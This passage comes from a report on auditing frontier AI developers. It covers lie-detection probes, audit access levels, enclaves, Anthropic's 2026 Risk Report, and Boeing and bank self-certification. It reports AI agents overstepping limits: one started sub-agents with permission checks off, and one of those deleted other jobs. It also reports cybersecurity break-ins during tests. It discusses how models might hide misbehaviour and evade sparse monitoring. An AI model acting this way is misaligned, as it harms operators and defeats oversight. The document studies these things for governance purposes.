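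Probes that saw only the model's decision scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score raised the probes' average by 0.08, and access to the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still carried traces of the input the developer had actually used. For probes with this additional access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model. Access was therefore decisive, but even with all of it the average was only about 0.69. A developer willing to invent false internal activity would presumably be harder to catch.

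For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used existing conversations in which language models had either answered truthfully or lied because an instruction told them to. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. Access to one internal layer, the one nearest the output, raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer and 100 conversations, the probe scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 conversations but without the layer. With the layer and 3,000 conversations, it scored 0.98.

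These results were for the kind of lies the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on new kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew something when a user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one kind of lie, a model under similar pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, and probes for two of the language models did no better than guessing. Scores on these lies were highest when the probe had only the text and word probabilities, and were modestly lower when it also had the model's internal activity.

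Training on more conversations also tended to make probes with access to the model's internals worse at detecting new lies. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned peculiarities of the lies in their training data, perhaps including traces of the instruction to lie. If so, deeper access gave them more peculiarities to learn.

### How far the results apply to frontier models

Each small classifier took five inputs and had fewer than 900 weights, so the figures for how many queries an auditor needs, or which layer is most useful, do not carry over to a frontier model. Some of the reasons behind the results still apply. A fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, whatever the model's size. And an auditor who gets only a yes or no answer cannot tell that the developer ran a different input unless the auditor already knows a good deal about the model. This is consistent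 with the limit Zhong and colleagues proved on what white-box tools can add.

The lie-detection experiment used models closer to those a judge would face. Scores based on the reply text alone ranged from 0.78 for the Mistral model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma, so if regulators had based a rule about access on one of these models, it would have been wrong for the other.

Goyal and colleagues also knew the right answer in every case, and needed it to train the probes. A judge of a frontier model has no comparable collection of lies that the model told for its own reasons, and the poor results on new kinds of lie suggest that this matters a lot. The experiments also didn't let auditors retrain a model, search its training data, choose each query based on earlier answers, or change the model's internal activity. The scores are minimums, because other audit methods might have done better with the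 same resources.

The experiments are weak evidence about how much access a judge of understanding needs, because none of the three tasks required the auditor to explain the model or check anyone else's explanation. They are better evidence against a law that requires only "white-box access", since an auditor of fairness might gain more from being allowed more queries. An auditor looking for deception has a stronger case for access to the model's internals, and Apollo Research argues that this case gets stronger as models get better at detecting tests.

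### How much confidence each level of audit gives

Access is also of little use without the time and authority to use it. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines access, time and authority into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a company's safety and security. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they know the practical difficulties and may also benefit from demand for audits. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

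| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What the audit should catch | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs, probabilities and written reasoning from several versions; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internal activity; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; staff from several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable tests | $1 million or more |
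| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights, training data and internal safety communications; any system or decision the auditor wants to examine | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with checks on the hardware, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception by a determined company | Several million dollars a year |

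At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they can't see. At AAL-2, they repeat some of its internal tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get, but they still assume the company isn't trying to deceive them. An AAL-3 auditor watches major decisions as they happen and must be paid by someone other than the company. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and aims for the certainty that the United States and China might want before relying on each other's promises.

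Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if significant investment began soon.

An AAL-3 auditor could conclude with great confidence that nobody at the company understood its model, so a high level does not mean that the company did well. For a judge of understanding, the important boundary is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor can use some internal activity, for example to look for hidden abilities, but comprehensive interpretability research begins only at AAL-3. A judge at the recommended levels would therefore have to rely heavily on the developer's own experiments for the evidence that best separates a true explanation from a plausible one.

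### Why developers refuse

The weights are the hardest thing to share. A thief who copied them would have a model that was very expensive to train, and could remove its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. A safety audit that led to such a theft would endanger the public as well as the company.

Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements in algorithms, including network design, halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, and competitors would like to know how those improvements work. Even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and structure. The training data may include private information about users that privacy law may forbid a company to share. A description of the safeguards would help anyone trying to bypass them.

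Companies may also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. Secrecy about training data can protect a company from copyright claims, and secrecy about model versions would let it submit one model for testing and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues list both as incentives but don't accuse any company of acting on them.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adds more ordinary risks, such as stolen passwords, accidental exposure and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends. Google supported the project, and its workshops included both frontier developers and evaluators. The report nevertheless treats the risks as a reason to manage access rather than refuse it.

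Casper and colleagues compare auditors with the developers' own staff. AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another, and those researchers take what they know with them. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement and professional penalties may be a smaller risk. This argument addresses the worry about trade secrets better than the worry about weights, because one careless or dishonest auditor could be enough for the weights to leak.

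But a judge does not need its own copy of the weights, because all the tests of an explanation described so far could run on machines that the developer controls. The judge would, however, have to trust that those machines run the right model and report the results accurately.

### Looking without taking

The simplest arrangement is for the judge to work on the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. An auditor in a secure room can have full white-box access with little risk of a leak, and can question the staff in person. This requires travel, vetting and supervision, and the developer may be able to watch the tests.

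With remote access, the auditor doesn't have to travel. The auditor develops an analysis on a mock version of the model and sends it to the developer to run on the real one. Casper and colleagues call this arrangement "de facto white-box" if the auditor can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. Designing such an arrangement is an open problem, because some results that look harmless would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Someone would also have to settle disputes about which requests were safe.

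A secure enclave is meant to let a judge test a model without seeing its weights, and without the developer seeing the test questions. It is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a fingerprint of the software running inside. The developer and the judge each check that the fingerprint matches software they have approved. The developer then sends in the weights, the judge sends in the test questions, and the enclave returns the agreed results and shuts down.

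In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried this with the help of OpenMined, a non-profit that makes the software. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and public questions about biology. The evaluation took under two hours once everything was in place, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025). In 2026 Google DeepMind put a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, into an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it on questions that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

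Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe the pilot's weaknesses in *Double Blind Evals*. Some of Google's code remained hidden from inspection because rewriting it would have taken too long, and AVERI accepted this. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude, but Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, and its services also signed and verified the fingerprint. The judge therefore had to place some trust in the company it was judging.

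Estimates of how much enclaves slow computing vary widely. Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed below 5 percent. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reported a much larger overhead in a prototype that ran on ordinary processors, and projected perhaps a fivefold overhead with suitable graphics chips. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes running large models entirely inside enclaves as impractical, and the main mathematical alternative, zero-knowledge proofs, as too computationally demanding for everyday use. The 2026 pilot needed one graphics chip, but the largest models would need many linked machines. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review have so far caused more delay than computing.

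The pilot solved the problem of secret questions, but the evaluators still judged the model only by its answers, as they would have through an ordinary connection, without seeing its workings. An enclave could in principle run white-box analyses too, but both sides would first have to approve the code, which is awkward when an investigator wants to follow up each surprise with a new experiment.

Staged access limits the risk by giving the judge only as much access as the case requires. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a step change or when the decision to deploy depends on the result. They believe these stages match three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The drawback is that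 someone must classify the model before examining it closely. It would be a mistake to wait for suspicious outputs before allowing access to the model's internals, because a model good at deception would not produce them.

### What each judge could realistically see

A developer has the weights, the data, the earlier versions and the people who built the model, and it can run new experiments without asking permission. Its safety team may have less access, since a company worried about theft has reason to limit who can use the weights, even among its own employees.

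A third-party auditor sees what its contract allows. AAL-1 was achievable in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of that year, given investment in security and common methods. An embedded evaluator might see much more, depending on the terms. But where access is voluntary, an auditor that asks for too much may not get the next contract. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it.

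A law could let a government agency demand records and interviews, and penalise a company that refused. The agency may also hold information about weapons that it cannot show to a developer, which makes an enclave especially useful. Without such a law, an agency is in much the same position as an auditor. In the 2024 trial, Anthropic could veto any computation that the British institute proposed. Beers and Toner want legislation that could require companies to accept important research they would rather decline. An agency with legal powers would still need people who knew which experiments to ask for, and a secure place to run them.

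## How do developers judge themselves today?

Anthropic's Risk Report, published in August 2026, is probably the fullest public example of a developer judging its own models. Its 186 pages cover misalignment, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment comes closest to what someone would need to judge whether a developer understands its model. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in these models "low". In February, when its best model was Claude Opus 4.6, it had rated a similar risk "very low but not negligible".

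### The argument for a low rating

Anthropic separates known faults, such as a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task, from faults that nobody has found. An unknown fault may be pervasive, so that it would show up across a wide range of inputs. Or it may be context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type, the risk is a product:

risk = probability that the fault exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards would not prevent

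The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this is true by definition and helps only if someone can estimate the terms. Anthropic estimates them in words such as "unlikely" and "low", and supports these estimates with eight claims.

| What Anthropic claims | What the claim mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour from the company | Tests of whether they can reason without writing it down or disguise their actions |
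| Known faults would do little catastrophic harm | Behaviour in tests and in use |
| Severe, unknown, pervasive faults are very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned ones, knowledge of the training, alignment tests |
| Severe, unknown, context-dependent faults would do little harm on average | Weaker versions of the same evidence, and how much a model would have to get right |
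| Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent faults | Monitoring of the models' use inside Anthropic |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from pervasive faults | Safeguards again, with much less confidence |
| Anthropic's list of eight routes to catastrophe is sufficient | The company's judgement |
| The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | The company's judgement of how hard this would be and who would want to do it |

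Anthropic does not claim in this chain that it can explain how its models work. In February it included "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of seven lines of evidence for one of four claims, and interpretability still plays a minor part. Yet the company defines misalignment by what happens inside a model. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it calls a computation misaligned if the computation could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object, even if the output looks harmless. Anthropic adds that full understanding might require interpretability tools "that may not currently exist". The company therefore often cannot observe misalignment as it defines it, and has to estimate it from behaviour and experience.

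Most of the argument depends on the claim that models are bad at hiding things. Anthropic has not seen severe, pervasive misalignment in its models, and it takes this as evidence that there is none, because a misaligned model would probably have left traces. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models were good at hiding things. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from tests, which a model good at hiding things might recognise. The claim may also stop being true soon, given how much better Mythos 5.2 is at solving problems without written reasoning.

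The claims about safeguards assume that a misaligned model would have to misbehave more than once. Anthropic expects that some of these attempts would happen where it was monitoring, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. This depends heavily on how much the company monitors. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, one automated monitor checks 25 percent of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of most other internal traffic in which models use tools.

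If this monitor samples at random and recognises all the misbehaviour it sees, then at the 25 percent rate it has a 94 percent chance of catching at least one of ten attempts (1 − 0.75¹⁰). At the 0.2 percent rate the chance is 2 percent, and it reaches 95 percent only after about 1,500 attempts. Other monitors overlap with this one, so the real chances may be much higher. But according to the blog, the cybersecurity incidents of 2026 all happened where the rate was 0.2 percent.

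Anthropic's monitoring missed some activity entirely. An employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

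Anthropic acknowledges that models may be better at hiding things than it believes, that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, and that context-dependent faults may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic repeatedly concedes an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged.

### Who checks the argument inside the company

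Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework behind these reports, the company's experts write each report and their colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors, learn of the decision afterwards. The report needs approval from both only if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger hard to avoid.

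Other employees can still object. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. The reviewers with the most relevant experience are on Hubinger's alignment stress-testing team. That team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's first attempt at such a report in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say the process led them to revise their account of the threats and supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models. Both groups of reviewers accepted the risk rating but doubted some of the evidence. The writers disagreed with some of the criticism and published the report before all the differences were settled.

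This suggests the review was useful, but the reviewers could not stop the company from going ahead. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out information that matters. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand one, but it did not for the August report. METR reviewed the misalignment section anyway, though *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication. In its policy, Anthropic also promises a roughly yearly outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right.

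A model gets a quicker review before staff begin using it, although Anthropic considers internal use more dangerous than use by customers. This review is mainly discussion among senior people, and most of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic did at first use Model 2 only in places with better controls. Mowshowitz suggests the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use.

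The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic had Claude review a draft report. The company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to its internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. After 24 minutes, Claude called the draft candid and largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also pointed out that a system for keeping certain material out of the training data had repeatedly failed, letting in some evaluations, and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not fully address them in the report.

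Few human reviewers could search so much material in 24 minutes, and these criticisms were specific enough for staff to check. But Mythos 5 was one of the two models whose alignment was in question. If it had been seriously misaligned and good at hiding this, it could have written the same review. The review can help show whether Anthropic reported its evidence fairly, but it adds almost nothing to the case that Mythos 5 is safe.

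### Why the rating rose

Anthropic had become less confident before August. In April, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and considered them tolerable at that level of ability but not for more capable models. In the first version of the assessment, Anthropic also said it believed it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. In a revision, it claimed only an achievable path to "significant improvement" on the faults it had identified in that model.

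Anthropic later investigated break-ins that happened during cybersecurity tests. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search missed some transcripts, which staff noticed in August only because they were collecting material to share with METR, an outside organization. Those transcripts led them to a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic did most of the investigation itself, and no outsider could easily have searched that much material.

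Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards but had not foreseen what they would lead to. This weakens the claim that known faults would do little harm, although none of the incidents was a catastrophe.

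Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that the risk rating rose from "very low" to "low" because uncertainty had increased. In the August report, the company maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Claude's review revealed that senior staff had disagreed about the change. Allowing for an error in the argument was sensible, but it meant that the rating did not follow from the eight claims, so an outsider who checked every claim could not have worked out the rating. Mowshowitz also noticed a simpler problem with "very low". Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts.

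### Eleven months with the filters off

The most informative error about self-judgement was in the report's section on biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that screen conversations, to block help with making such weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A software setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

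After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The company's teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger, but it now thought it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. It also corrected its February assessment of the risk from known biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low".

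Anthropic is unlikely to have published this if it wanted only to look good. It could search the old conversations because it had kept them, and it knew which exchanges came from its own staff. An auditor might have needed months to get permission to read them. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards. Anthropic may therefore look worse than companies that have the same problem but have not looked for it.

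But the February verdict was wrong when Anthropic published it. The company had not thought of the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and its reviewers evidently did not catch the omission. An outsider with their own list of places to look might have asked about them. The reassuring result also depends on a search by one of Anthropic's own models, and the public has only the company's account of that search.

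### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards that each threshold requires. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Stronger safeguards then became a condition of release.

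These thresholds measure what a model can do, not how well the company understands it. OpenAI has moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's approach. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats a full safety case, an argument backed by evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a long-term aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, relies mainly on keeping models in closed environments during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely.

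Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. Once a model reaches a level, the company writes a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release. So all three companies write their own tests and choose who reviews the results. None of them requires an explanation of how the model works before release.

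### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, leaves developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own models and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework explaining how it makes these judgments, and must follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

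SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers. But it doesn't require any official to examine the model or judge the developer's reasoning. A developer could comply by publishing and following a framework that hardly mentions understanding the model.

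New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given courts a standard to apply to the model itself. The final version dropped the ban and follows California's approach. It sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, at 72 hours, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, and creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

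Anthropic's Risk Reports go further than these laws require, and the company addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. Much of the most useful material, including the account of the missing classifiers, therefore appeared under a policy that Anthropic can change.

### The case for self-certification

The developer's expertise and access are the best reasons to let it judge, and the transcript searches show the value of both. Speed is another reason. Anthropic's policy would normally give an outside reviewer 30 days to comment on a risk report, during which staff might already be using a newer model. A delay could be harmful if the new model has better safeguards than the one it replaces. But speed matters less for a model that introduces a new danger, and a reviewer who already works inside the company would not have to start from scratch with each release.

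Self-certification also makes clear who is responsible. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot claim that an auditor or an agency approved the decision. This is an advantage only if a bad decision has consequences for the people who made it. A fine of $1 million is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, and no fine would be enough after a catastrophe.

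There is also some evidence that developers can reach conclusions they would rather avoid. OpenAI delayed Astra because it could not rule out critical abilities, and then confirmed that the model had them. Anthropic raised its own risk rating even though it believed it could have defended the old one. The Astra decision is better evidence because OpenAI lost time, whereas Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). However, a company probably finds it easier to announce that its model is dangerously capable, which may impress customers, than to admit that it does not understand the model.

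### The case against

A developer earns money from a model only by using or selling it, and its internal reviewers work for the people who want to release it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whether or not the report is correct, a company can reorganise its internal reviewers without anyone else's approval. Anthropic's protections for employees who report problems reduce this weakness, but they work only if an employee is willing to accuse the company.

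Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic once committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or strong evidence that its competitors have made a good case that their own models are safe. The reasoning may be correct, but it makes the amount of evidence required depend partly on how competitors behave. An American agency would face a similar problem with Chinese developers, although it could hold all American companies to the same standard.

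The hardest objection to answer is that the developer chooses the test and can change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant groups. Since May 2026, it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The company acknowledges that its models may give significant help but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. In July it also clarified that a model that greatly sped up research would not meet its threshold for automated research if overall progress stayed level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI also began rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the critical threshold.

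Developers can reply that they wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew what the models would be like, and that keeping a bad threshold would not make anyone safer. Anthropic publishes its changes with reasons, so critics can object. Anthropic's tests also go out of date. In August, the company said that its most concrete tests of research ability no longer registered improvements. Mowshowitz accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changing a threshold when a model is about to cross it. He expects developers to move a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to act on a danger even if the model has not technically crossed a threshold. That may often lead to good decisions, but the protection then comes mostly from the developer's judgement.

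Anthropic currently certifies itself, but its policy suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. Anthropic and its rivals have held models back because of what the models could do, but there seems to be no public case of a developer delaying a release because it could not explain how its model worked.

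## What happened when aircraft makers and banks certified themselves?

Aircraft makers and banks have judged their own complex systems for much longer than AI developers have, but regulators are involved in both industries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, writes the safety standards that Boeing's staff apply to new aircraft. Banking supervisors must approve the risk models that large banks use to calculate how much capital they need. AI developers have more freedom than aircraft makers or banks because they mostly write the standards they use to judge their own systems.

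### How Boeing employees act for the regulator

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the government. A manufacturer can set up a unit of its own employees who check designs against the FAA's standards and approve them on the agency's behalf. FAA rules require the manufacturer to protect these employees from pressure by the rest of the company.

The manufacturer first writes certification plans, which explain how it will show that each part of the aircraft meets the standards. The FAA then chooses which decisions to keep for its own engineers. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the FAA delegated about 40 percent of the plans for the 737 MAX at the start and more as the project went on. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017 and set up the review team after two of the aircraft had crashed.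 A former chairman of the US accident investigation board led the team, and its 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office had to cover five airliner programmes with two technical staff on each, some of them new to the work.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX was the latest version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the size and position of its engines led Boeing to add software called MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual turns at high speed. In flight tests the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed, so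 Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions and made it much more aggressive.

MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated nose-down commands as safety issues.

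In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed soon after taking off from Jakarta. The FAA required new instructions for pilots, but other MAX aircraft kept flying until an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reported that investigators suspected MCAS had reacted to one faulty sensor in both cases.

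When Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, it assumed that a pilot would recognise the problem and respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would have moved only 1.08 degrees by then, which a pilot should have been able to overcome. But the four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported it. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

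### How the regulator missed it

The FAA originally planned to review the MCAS safety documents itself, but later delegated the review to Boeing's unit. Boeing had applied for approval of the MAX as a change to an existing aircraft, so many of its documents were revisions of older ones, and it spread the description of MCAS across several of them. It did not update some of the plans when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's analysis of possible failures, too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal records. The draft pilot manual mentioned MCAS, but the final one did not, so the FAA board that assesses training needs did not fully know about the system either.

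The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA could have filled some of these gaps. But under the company's procedures, they were supposed to try to solve a problem within their unit before involving FAA experts. They could contact the FAA directly only to understand its methods better, and then had to send their unit a summary of the conversation. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on these employees.

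Boeing had all the information it needed to understand MCAS, but it apparently never put that information together. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that no one had assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had also reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about how pilots would respond to a faulty sensor, without formally checking whether they still held once MCAS was added. Boeing's better access and greater expertise did not ensure that it understood its own system.

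The reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This is plausible, because comparing several sensors is an established way to protect against the failure of one. But the FAA's standards were also flawed, and an FAA engineer who followed the official guidance might have accepted the four-second assumption too. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for approving changes to an existing aircraft, but the rule did not adequately address how separate changes combine.

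The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the crashes on engineers' faulty assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the committee's main themes. The majority party's staff wrote the committee's report, which is harsher than the international review, which raised the possibility of "inadequate communications". A regulator that depends on the company's documents may not be able to tell concealment from poor communication.

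### What speaks for delegation, and what changed

Delegation is common among the world's aviation authorities, and airliners became very safe under it. By 2019 the five-year average was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, and only one airline passenger had died in an accident in the United States in more than ten years. These figures reflect everything that makes flying safe, including pilot training and accident investigation, so they don't show how much delegation contributed. But they suggest that a manufacturer's staff can sometimes be trusted to certify its work.

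The FAA's 24 engineers also could not realistically have done the work of a unit of 1,500 people. If the FAA had taken back every decision without hiring, it would probably have delayed new aircraft or checked them superficially. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe, provided that the regulator stays involved. In this case the FAA had too few specialists to do so, and some of its engineers had limited experience with important parts of the aircraft.

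Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems like MCAS. Before the agency delegates decisions about critical design features, it must check assumptions about how pilots will behave. It approves new members of a manufacturer's certification unit individually, and the law forbids managers to interfere with the unit's work.

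In 2019 the FAA took over the final inspection and certification of each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it returned part of this work to Boeing, and the company and the agency began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. The returned authority does not include judging whether a design is sound. The certificates confirm only that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

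### How banks came to measure their own risk

Banks fund their loans partly with capital, which is the owners' money and absorbs losses when borrowers do not repay. Left alone, banks tend to hold less capital than would be best for everyone else, so regulators set a minimum. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, generally set it at 8 percent of a company loan, however risky the company was. Banks therefore had a reason to prefer riskier borrowers, who paid more interest but required no more capital.

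The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, were supposed to fix this. They allowed a bank to use its own model to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A standard formula converts this probability into a risk weight, and the bank then needs

capital = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan

A loan of €100 requires €8 of capital at a risk weight of 100 percent but only €3.92 at 49 percent, the average for German loans under the new system.

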